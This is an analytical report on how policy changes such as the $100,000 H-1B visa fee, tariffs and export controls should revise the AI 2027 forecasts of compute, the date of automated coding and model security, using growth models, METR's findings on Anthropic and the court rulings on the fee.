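# How policy changes should move forecasts of AI compute, automated coding and model security

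## The three forecasts and the policies they assume

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Five writers, with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, published it in April 2025 along with a set of research supplements. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems take over coding in March 2027, then research, and by December 2027 they far outperform people at all mental work. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, runs some months behind and steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. The story's dates and quantities rely on numerical forecasts, and the forecasters assumed a good deal about government policy.

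In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, a visa American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Employers pay it once, for most new applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump H-1B Fees Pose Threats to AI Startups’ Access to Talent* (2025). In response, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong said that three parts of AI 2027 now needed another look: how much computing power is available, when AI will match the best human coders, and how well companies guard their models. The commenter also mentioned the difficulty of building factories in the United States, but did not estimate how large any revision should be, for lack of data.

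Visa fees can affect the supply of researchers, and tariffs the supply of chips. How far either should move a forecast date depends on what the forecasters held fixed. A policy shock is a decision by a government or company that changes an input the forecast took as given.

### The supplements

AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements. The commenter named the three that cover computing power, the date of automated coding ("timelines") and security. The other two cover how quickly AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence ("takeoff") and what goals such systems would have. Policy also affects takeoff, but largely through the date at which AI takes over coding, since the takeoff forecast starts there.

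The year in the title, 2027, was the single year the team thought most likely when they published. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

### Computing power

People in the field call computing power "compute". Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, counts it in H100-equivalents, that is, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, the widely used top chip of 2024. Nvidia's later B200 does about 2.5 times as many operations a second, so 100,000 B200s count as 250,000 H100-equivalents. His main figures are these:

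| | Early 2025 | End of 2027 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 100 million | 2.25x |
| Leading company's share | 5–10% | 15–20% | about 1.5x |
| Leading company's compute (H100-equivalents) | about 500,000 | 15–20 million | 3.4x |
| China's share | about 12% | about 12% | roughly flat |

The world figure is the product of two annual growth rates, 1.35x for chip efficiency and 1.65x for the chip area that factories produce. Dean found that production would be held back by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the high-bandwidth memory itself. Wafer production, the making of the silicon, has spare capacity until about the end of 2027. After that, he expects it to become the limit and cut the growth of chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year. The forecast therefore already includes a slowdown,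 but it begins just after the period the story depends on.

The leading company's compute grows faster than the world's because its share also rises. World compute grows 2.25x a year and the company's share grows 1.5x, so its compute grows about 3.4x a year, or roughly fortyfold over the three years from the end of 2024. Dean considers the production and distribution figures fairly well informed and independent of the story. He is much less sure how the company will divide its compute among uses, and labels that part a best guess. He estimates that serving customers will fall from about a third of the company's compute in 2024 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027, while research experiments will rise from 4% to 35%.

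That division matters for policy because only some of a company's compute improves the next model. R&D compute is the part used to train models and run research experiments rather than serve customers. Dean's shares for R&D (training, data generation, experiments and AI research assistants) add up to about 65% of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 83% at the end of 2027. A company that loses some chips can therefore protect its research for a while by serving fewer customers, though its revenue would fall.

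### The date of automated coding

The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecasts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as an AI system that the company could use to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers could therefore run 30,000 agents. The definition covers writing and running experiments, but not choosing which ones are worth running.

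An Automated Coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone, is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project adopted this milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the model it succeeded. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers before either milestone is reached. An engineer who needs two days with AI for work that would take three days without it has an uplift of 1.5.

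Lifland and Jurkovic reached their dates by two methods. One extends the trend in time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, which is 50% unless otherwise specified. For example, a model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a stricter 80% success rate. They assumed the horizon would double about every four and a half months, with some chance that the doublings would speed up or slow down, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's central guess for the required horizon was ten years of work, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

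The other method starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks. It then adds time for each gap between those tasks and real work, such as bigger codebases or vague instructions with no automatic tests to check the result.

After adjusting for factors outside both models, Lifland put his median at 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a median of 2033. The ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from 2026 to beyond 2050. A policy shock that moves the forecast by a few months would barely change an interval that wide, so its effect is better judged by how far it shifts the median.

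The trend method is also awkward to revise for a change in compute or the number of researchers, because neither is an input. Its inputs are the present horizon, the horizon required, the doubling time and its drift, an adjustment for cost and speed, and the lag between internal and public models. The doubling time already reflects growth in compute and research staff, because both were growing fast during the years in which horizons lengthened. A reader who thinks either will now grow more slowly has to work out a new doubling time by some other method.

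### Security

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers learned during training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same compute. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes on servers in data centres, whereas an employee can memorise a secret and leave with it.

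Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, rates the protection of weights and of secrets separately for this reason. He adapts a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which grades a developer by the strongest attacker it can withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they come.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state agencies.
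- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Dean forecasts when the leading American and Chinese developers will reach each level, and therefore whether a theft is likely to succeed at a given date. He expects secrets to be much harder to defend than weights.

### How the forecasts connect

Progress in the scenario comes from training with more compute and from finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with four times the training compute and algorithms twice as efficient has eight times the effective compute.

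AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to more compute and about half to better algorithms. It uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so OpenBrain makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would take a week and a half without AI's help. Overall progress speeds up less, because AI research assistants do not make chips arrive any sooner. If half of normal progress runs *m* times as fast and the other half runs at its old speed, the total runs at (*m* + 1)/2 times the old speed. The story's multiplier for June 2027 is 10, which makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast, a figure the team gives as about 5.

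Automated coding speeds up algorithmic progress much less than it speeds up coding. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips to run on and researchers with good judgement still have to choose them. Compute is therefore needed both for training runs and for the experiments that produce better algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that even in June 2027, with AI doing most of the work, removing the remaining humans would slow OpenBrain's research by half.

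The later steps follow quickly in AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which assigns a multiplier of 25 to an AI that matches the best humans at all of AI research and 250 to one that is vastly better. Anything that delays the superhuman coder also delays these steps, and may lengthen the intervals between them if compute is scarce at the time.

In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain. China's DeepCent still advances only half as fast as OpenBrain in the summer of 2027, which AI Futures Project attributes mainly to its lack of compute. How useful a stolen model is depends on how many chips the thief has, so the security forecast depends on the compute forecast and on export policy.

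### Which forecasts shaped the story

The team worked out only some of the supplements before writing the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the compute forecast was largely complete early on and that the team used its numbers directly in the scenario. They did much the same with the forecast of AI goals. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff work did influence the spacing of the milestones. The security forecast was between these two cases. By the team's account, it confirmed that a theft of weights was likely and settled some details, but didn't change the plot much.

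The story puts superhuman AI in 2027 because that was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but Lifland said that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the whole team still saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. The compute numbers, by contrast, were easy to adjust, and changing them seldom affected much else in the plot.

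For the LessWrong commenter's purpose, the supplements should therefore be revised, because March 2027 is a date in a story and no calculation produces it. A policy shock should move the forecasters' distributions, and one can then check whether that date is still near the middle of them or is now closer to the early edge.

### The policies behind the numbers

Some of the policy assumptions are in the text of the supplements. Others one has to infer from what the forecasters left out.

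| Forecast | What it takes for granted | Stated or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips and parts cross borders without heavy new duties | Silent |
| Compute | American export controls on China stay poorly enforced | Stated |
| Compute | Builders and power companies keep pace with chip deliveries | Silent |
| Timelines | Companies can go on hiring researchers from abroad | Silent |
| Timelines | No government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant disruption of supply chains | Stated |
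| Security | The government helps the leading company to protect its weights | Stated |

The compute forecast depends heavily on open trade. Dean models production mainly on two firms, TSMC of Taiwan and SK Hynix of South Korea, because they hold about 90% and 60% of their respective markets. Most of the hardware in an American data centre therefore depends on imports, yet he does not mention tariffs. He does address exports, explicitly assuming that China keeps its share because smuggling continues and its own factories make large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Stricter enforcement could lower that share, and a decision to sell China better chips could raise it.

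The forecast's assumptions about construction are harder to see. Dean estimates that AI data centres will draw 15 gigawatts worldwide in 2025 and 62 in 2027, most of it in the United States. But he calculates the power from the number of chips and never uses it to limit that number. If a state refused to connect new data centres to its grid, his calculation would not change, though in practice some of the chips would sit idle.

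The visa fee disturbed the assumption about foreign talent. Kraus (2025) argues in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that foreign-born researchers power America's advantage in AI. In the scenario, new security clearances push some non-Americans out of OpenBrain's work in May 2027. AI Futures Project calls this loss "only somewhat costly" because AI does so much of the work by then. That assessment does not apply to September 2025, when far less of the research was automated and companies still depended on the people they could hire.

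The assumption of no slowdowns differs from the others because it makes the timelines forecast conditional, so the forecast covers only cases in which that assumption holds. A government order to stop large training runs would not prove Lifland and Jurkovic wrong, but it would require a new forecast. Tariffs and visa fees are harder to classify. A tariff that makes servers somewhat more expensive is hardly a "significant" disruption of supply, and nobody intends it to slow AI, so the forecast still applies, although its inputs are slightly off.

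Dean thinks private companies will probably need substantial government support to secure their models against the most capable states. In his forecast, Washington steps in after Agent-2 is stolen. Acting a year earlier might prevent the theft, and if the government never acted, later models would be exposed too.

In the scenario, the White House tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and draws up plans to seize rival companies' data centres. But nearly all of this happens in 2027, after AI has begun to do most of the research. The real policy changes of 2025 and 2026 came earlier, leaving more time for their effects to build up.

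Delays build up if an input's growth rate falls for good, but not if the input drops once and then grows as before. Suppose the world's compute grows 2.25x a year. If a shock removes a fifth of it, the stock is back at its old level in a little over three months, and every later target slips by that same amount. If growth instead falls to 2x a year, a tenfold increase arrives about six months late and a hundredfold increase almost a year late.

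## Slower compute growth and the date of automated coding

Algorithms keep improving while compute is delayed, though more slowly if researchers have fewer chips for experiments, so reaching a compute target a year late need not delay automated coding by a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out the combined effect and concludes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of R&D compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

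### The derivation

The argument uses continuous growth rates, written g. A quantity that triples in a year has g = ln 3, or about 1.10, and one that grows 1.5x in a year has g = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, which simplifies the algebra.

A model's time horizon, Y, depends on its effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. The horizon then grows at the rate

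g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A)

The growth of algorithms, g_A, comes from a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute a company spends on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A makes the growth rate of algorithms proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so λ g_E must equal β g_A. Hence

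g_A = (λ/β) g_E

When growth in experiment compute slows, algorithmic progress slows gradually towards its new rate. At present growth rates, half of that slowdown happens within months.

Whitfill and his co-authors then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, so that both grow at the same rate g. Substituting gives

g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, provided γ does not change as models improve. The evidence for a constant γ is that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 while compute also grew at a steady rate, so the ratio between the two rates was steady. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon is a power law in effective compute and extend that law beyond 2025. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

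They admit that one assumption is disputable. In this version, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so neither more researchers nor AI labour can speed it up. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. If this happened, the equation would no longer apply.

### Adding researchers

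An appendix to the paper brings people back in. Researchers, L, now share the work with experiment compute, and α is the weight of researchers in the mix. The result is

g_Y = γ [g_C + (λ/β)((1−α) g_E + α g_L)]

The first term in the brackets is the growth of training compute. The rest is algorithmic progress, which now depends on how fast experiment compute grows (g_E) and how fast the research staff grows (g_L). When α is zero, the formula reduces to the compute-only version.

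For OpenAI, Anson Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95. The research institute Epoch AI found that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6x a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the calculation counts chips twice, in training and in experiments, but researchers only once. If a company that buys fewer chips also hires fewer people, as it might when investment falls sharply, horizon growth falls by the full 50%.

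An α of 0.67 gives researchers twice the weight of experiment compute, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that compute is the only bottleneck. The two versions produce similar forecasts for a compute slowdown but very different ones for a change in labour, such as a fall in hiring after a visa fee or a surge of AI workers.

### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Each family comes in several sizes that share the same algorithms, so differences in horizon within a family should reflect compute alone. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with the same slope for every family.

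They fitted one slope to 30 data points and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest one. The team therefore calculated the least compute that could have reached each model's training error with the best balance of size and data. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.949.

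The fit covers roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute but uses only two model families, Llama and Qwen. Their horizons are also rough, because the team measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks. Some levelling off remained after the adjustment. When the team let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved to 0.972 and the projected delays grew much longer. The delays in the main results are therefore a lower bound if returns are diminishing and an upper bound if they are increasing.

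The same slope implies that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. That interval is too wide to tell us much about the split between chips and ideas. The test could not settle the split anyway, because algorithms do not vary within a family. It provides evidence about γ but does not show whether algorithmic progress depends mainly on compute.

### OpenAI's spending plan

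The paper's projection multiplies expected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. The team reconstructed OpenAI's R&D spending since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025, and after that they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

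Under this plan, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay grows from four years to seven, because models reach the higher standard later and more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth has slowed. Longer tasks are also delayed more, for the same reason.

More recent horizon data point to a date earlier than 2033. In its December 2025 post on the AI Futures Model, AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time at about four months. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks roughly three to four years after the paper's publication. At four months, it would take about two years, which puts one-month tasks near the start of 2028. OpenAI's planned slowdown begins at about that time, so most of the four-year delay would disappear.

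The faster pace may not last. In the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that it came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. Once reinforcement learning uses most of their training compute, companies can no longer expand it faster than compute as a whole, so he expected the pace to fall back towards its long-run average.

One of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's August 2026 update said he expected more capital spending on AI than he had in December 2025. Higher spending could delay a slowdown in compute growth. In a projection where the growth rate eventually halves, each year of delay brings any milestone reached after the slowdown forward by a year.

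The 2033 date is therefore probably too late, but a slowdown could still considerably delay milestones that require longer horizons. Eli Lifland estimates that an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model requires a horizon of about 125 years of work, as AI Futures Project confirmed in reply to a reader. That is about 1,500 times as long as a one-month task, or ten and a half further doublings, and many of those doublings could come after 2028.

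### A base case for comparing shocks

Given starting values, the formula that includes researchers converts any change in compute or hiring growth into a delay. The illustrative values below are round numbers close to published estimates and don't describe any particular company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| g_C | Growth of training compute | 3x a year (1.10) |
| g_E | Growth of experiment compute | 3x a year (1.10) |
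| g_L | Growth in the number of researchers | 1.5x a year (0.41) |
| λ/β | Gain from more research, relative to how fast ideas get harder | 1 |
| α | Weight of researchers in algorithmic progress | 0.5 |
| γ | Lengthening of the horizon per 1% more effective compute | Cancels out |
| | Time until an Automated Coder | 36 months |

With these values, the bracket in the formula, which is the yearly growth rate of effective compute, is 1.10 + (0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.41), or about 1.85. If R&D compute grows 2.5x a year instead of 3x, its growth rate falls from 1.10 to 0.92 and the bracket falls to about 1.58. The distance to an Automated Coder is the same, so the time needed rises by a factor of 1.85/1.58, from 36 months to about 42. γ does not affect this result because it multiplies both speeds equally.

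The next table shows the months until an Automated Coder under larger slowdowns for the compute-only version, the base case, and the base case with α and λ/β set to the OpenAI estimates from Whitfill and colleagues.

| R&D compute growth | Compute only | Base case | OpenAI estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2.5x a year | 43 | 42 | 42 |
| 2x a year | 57 | 54 | 52 |
| 1.73x a year (half the growth rate) | 72 | 65 | 63 |

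For modest slowdowns, the choice of version hardly matters. The figures in every column are slightly too high because algorithmic progress slows some months after compute growth does. They are also based on a slowdown that begins immediately. If compute growth falls to 2.5x after a year, the slower rate applies only to the remaining 24 months, and the delay is about four months instead of six.

If a company instead loses a fifth of its R&D compute once and then resumes growth at 3x a year, automated coding arrives only about two months later in the base case, even counting the experiments the company could not run.

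The figure of 36 months was also chosen for convenience. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, a little over two years away, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, the group expected AI able to take over AI research itself, a harder milestone, in 2027, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A reader with a different date can rescale the result, because a fall from 3x to 2.5x adds about 17% to the remaining time, or two months if 12 months remain.

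### When AI does some of the research

The base case counts human researchers only. The AI Futures Model uses the same law of diminishing returns to research but lets AI contribute labour. Its main inputs are projections of the leading company's compute and human workforce. Automation arises within the model, through a loop:

1. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders.
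2. The company's effective compute serves as the measure of capability.
3. Higher effective compute lets AI do a larger share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve, and do each of them more efficiently.
4. Human and AI coders together supply the coding labour. One task is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the total. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns: four times the labour counts as only about twice as much.
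5. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each one is worth.
6. The resulting research effort improves algorithms, by less each time as ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and the loop returns to the third step.

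The model also needs a value for the effective compute at which an Automated Coder arrives. The original version set this value from METR's time-horizon trend, much as the AI 2027 timelines forecast had done. The August 2026 version from AI Futures Project adds two other methods, one based on the growth of coding uplift and one based on the revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters trust the uplift method most because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would need.

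In this loop, AI labour can cushion a cut in compute growth, because progress no longer depends only on chips and human hiring. But AI labour runs on chips and improves only as effective compute rises, so slower compute growth also delays AI's help.

Two variations on the base case show how large each effect could be. In the first, AI assistance has doubled the pace of progress, from 1.85 to 3.70 a year, and the cut from 3x to 2.5x does not affect that assistance. The cut then removes 7% of total growth instead of 15%, and 36 months become about 39. In the second, AI does all the research labour, and the number of AI workers grows with both chips and algorithmic efficiency, so g_L = g_C + g_A. Substituting this into the formula gives g_A = 2g_C and total growth of 3g_C. Progress is again strictly proportional to compute growth, because steady human hiring no longer contributes to it, and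 36 months become about 43.

This cut therefore causes a delay of about three to seven months across quite different assumptions about AI labour. The AI Futures Model includes both effects, and their relative size changes as automation advances.

Compute assumptions explain part of the gap between this model's dates and those of the AI 2027 timelines model. The gap is about five years under Lifland's median settings, and AI Futures Project attributes about one year of it to slower projected growth in compute and human labour. About one more year comes from counting experiment compute as an input to research, which the AI 2027 model did not include. About two more years come from expecting AI assistance to help less before full automation.

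In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that it projects slower growth in compute and human labour in later years, which spreads out the late end of its forecast. A shock that delays automated coding therefore pushes it into years of slower growth, which lengthens the delay. The base case omits this effect because its growth rates are fixed.

The forecasters also disagree with Whitfill's team about γ. They think each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. A reader who described himself as a physicist objected that the trend could stay exponential and AI could still be superhuman with a horizon of about ten years, which is longer than the coding work in a typical career. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reasonable alternative. The choice of trend affects the forecast far more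 than a modest slowdown in compute does. In December 2025, switching to a purely exponential trend delayed his Automated Coder date by five years.

### Does compute or labour limit AI research?

Six months is a fair estimate of how long a modest slowdown in compute growth would delay automated coding, whichever research input matters more. For larger shocks, and for shocks to hiring, the length of the delay depends on what limits research.

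The case for compute starts from the chips that experiments need. If a company had ten times as many coders and no more chips, many of them would be waiting to run experiments. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, restates this objection with a formula that economists use for production from capital and labour. Applied to research, it is

R = [a K^ρ + (1−a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

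where R is research output, K is compute, L is labour, a sets their relative weight and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. If ρ is below zero, output has a ceiling. However much labour a company adds, it cannot pass that ceiling without more compute.

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. With equal weights, unlimited labour can only double research output if ρ is −1, but can raise it almost 90-fold if ρ is −0.155, the median in the AI Futures Model. The model's own 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times the present pace. The base case corresponds to a ρ of zero, where there is no ceiling, though each addition of labour helps less than the one before.

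Those who doubt that compute will hold research back argue that one cannot tell from the formula how close today's companies are to the ceiling. The managers of a laboratory with modern chips and a single slow researcher could fit the same formula to it and conclude that more labour would barely help, even though a thousand more researchers would plainly transform the laboratory. Today's companies might be making a similar mistake about AI labour.

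The best recent evidence for this side comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

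This is hard to reconcile with the compute-only equation, in which the pace of progress doubles only if compute growth doubles. The version with researchers is consistent with it if AI counts as research labour. But in the base case, labour would have to grow about fortyfold a year, instead of 1.5x, to sustain the new pace by itself. A much smaller, sudden jump in labour can speed up progress temporarily, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project later discovered that the AI 2027 timelines model had left this out, because it implicitly treated a lasting doubling of research labour's productivity as a lasting doubling of the growth rate.

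METR's evidence also partly supports the other side. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet the company was progressing only about twice as fast. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain much of that gap, but so could exaggeration in the staff estimates, which came from informal Slack polls that METR regarded as very weak evidence.

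METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no sign of one that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Infobae notes that METR's index of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

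Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster.

The finding shows that research at one leading company can speed up without faster growth in training compute, but not whether it would stay as fast if compute growth slowed. METR's statement about training compute does not cover the chips that run Anthropic's AI assistants. METR also did not observe a company whose compute growth had fallen, which is the situation a policy shock would create.

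## The $100,000 visa fee and the supply of AI researchers

In the version of the growth model that counts people, a visa restriction delays automated coding only if it leaves the leading company with fewer researchers. The September 2025 fee probably kept very few researchers out, because the government exempted most of the people AI companies hire and federal courts stopped the fee after less than nine months.

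### What the proclamation required

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed Proclamation 10973, which barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers had paid $100,000. *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025) set the rule to run for 12 months from 21 September, unless the president extended it. It also let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a worker, a company or an industry in the national interest. Trump aimed the measure mainly at firms that supply outsourced IT staff, which he accused of replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers. He said companies could still hire "the best of the best".

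Employers were at first unsure who had to pay. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) applied the payment to any new petition, an employer's application for a particular worker. But the proclamation told officials to hold back decisions on petitions for workers "currently outside the United States", and the agencies adopted that narrower reading. Employers did not have to pay for renewals or for foreign students already in the country, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers, according to Mint's *H-1B visa update*. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* said the government had revoked no existing visas.

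Few employers could expect a national-interest exemption from the fee. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes guidance from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions, under which exemptions must be "extraordinarily rare" and are allowed only when no American worker is available for the job. However, the proclamation covered only the H-1B. A researcher with a strong record can often qualify instead for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no annual limit.

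### The courts and the extension

Twenty states challenged the fee in Massachusetts, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July, the federal appeals court in Boston refused to suspend his ruling while the government appealed (Law360, *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee*).

On 18 September 2026, three days before the fee was due to lapse, Trump signed a second proclamation extending it to 21 September 2027. Twelve days later, a federal court in California blocked the agencies from enforcing either version until they complete the formal rulemaking that federal law requires, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. The government appealed on 9 October. It also asked the California court to pause the case,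 and the judge will hear that request on 14 January 2027, according to the National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case*. In a separate challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a district judge in Washington, DC, upheld the fee in December 2025, and the appeals court there heard argument on 9 March 2026.

*US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that USCIS began approving some petitions without the payment in October, according to what the law firm Meltzer Hellrung told clients. The government still could not enforce the fee as of 4 December, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). Employers who file now may still have to pay later, because USCIS says it intends to collect the fee if a higher court lifts the orders blocking it. The fee was in force from 21 September 2025 to 8 June 2026, about eight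 and a half months, and there is some chance that it returns.

### What happened to applications

Most private employers must enter a lottery each spring for a limited number of new H-1B visas. They submitted about 211,600 registrations for fiscal 2027, 38% fewer than the year before, according to press reports. The Trump administration published further figures with the extension, which The Tribune summarises in *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee requirement for another year*:

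- Employers had made the $100,000 payment for just over 700 petitions in the first year.
- Requests to bring workers in through American consulates fell by nearly 97% between the fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2027 seasons.
- Registrations by the largest outsourcing firms fell from 24,946 to 2,055, or 92%.
- The share of registrations for people with at least an American master's degree rose from 45.1% to 66.1%.

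The last figure rose mainly because registrations for people without advanced American degrees fell sharply, although the administration presents it as a shift towards skilled workers. The percentages and reported totals imply that registrations for people with American master's degrees or higher fell by roughly a tenth, from about 154,000 to 140,000, while registrations for everyone else fell by about three-fifths.

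The fee was only one cause of the fall in H-1B lottery registrations. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security changed the lottery to give better-paid jobs better odds. A job at the highest of four wage levels now gets four entries, and a job at the lowest gets one. This gave outsourcing firms with many low-paid jobs less reason to enter, even for workers already in the country. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* also attributes part of the decline from a peak of more than 780,000 to earlier reforms against duplicate entries. The fall in consular requests is better evidence of the fee's effect, because the fee applied to workers abroad while the new lottery applied to everyone.

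None of these figures is specific to AI researchers. Amazon had the most approved H-1B workers in fiscal 2026, followed by Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Apple and Microsoft, according to the Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*. A company like Anthropic is much smaller, so the national H-1B total could fall sharply while Anthropic's hiring grew.

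Press reports say that certified applications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose. Before an employer files a visa petition, the Department of Labor must certify its application, which covers pay and working conditions. The rise suggests that these companies still wanted foreign staff. It does not measure arrivals, because employers also need certification for renewals and for workers who change jobs, and a certified application may never lead to a hire.

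### Laboratories, start-ups, universities and students

The leading laboratories could easily have paid the $100,000 fee, which is the price of three or four H100 chips. All American employers together paid about $70 million in the first year. The new lottery probably helped the laboratories, because a new graduate offered a salary at the top wage level gets four entries and now competes with fewer registrations.

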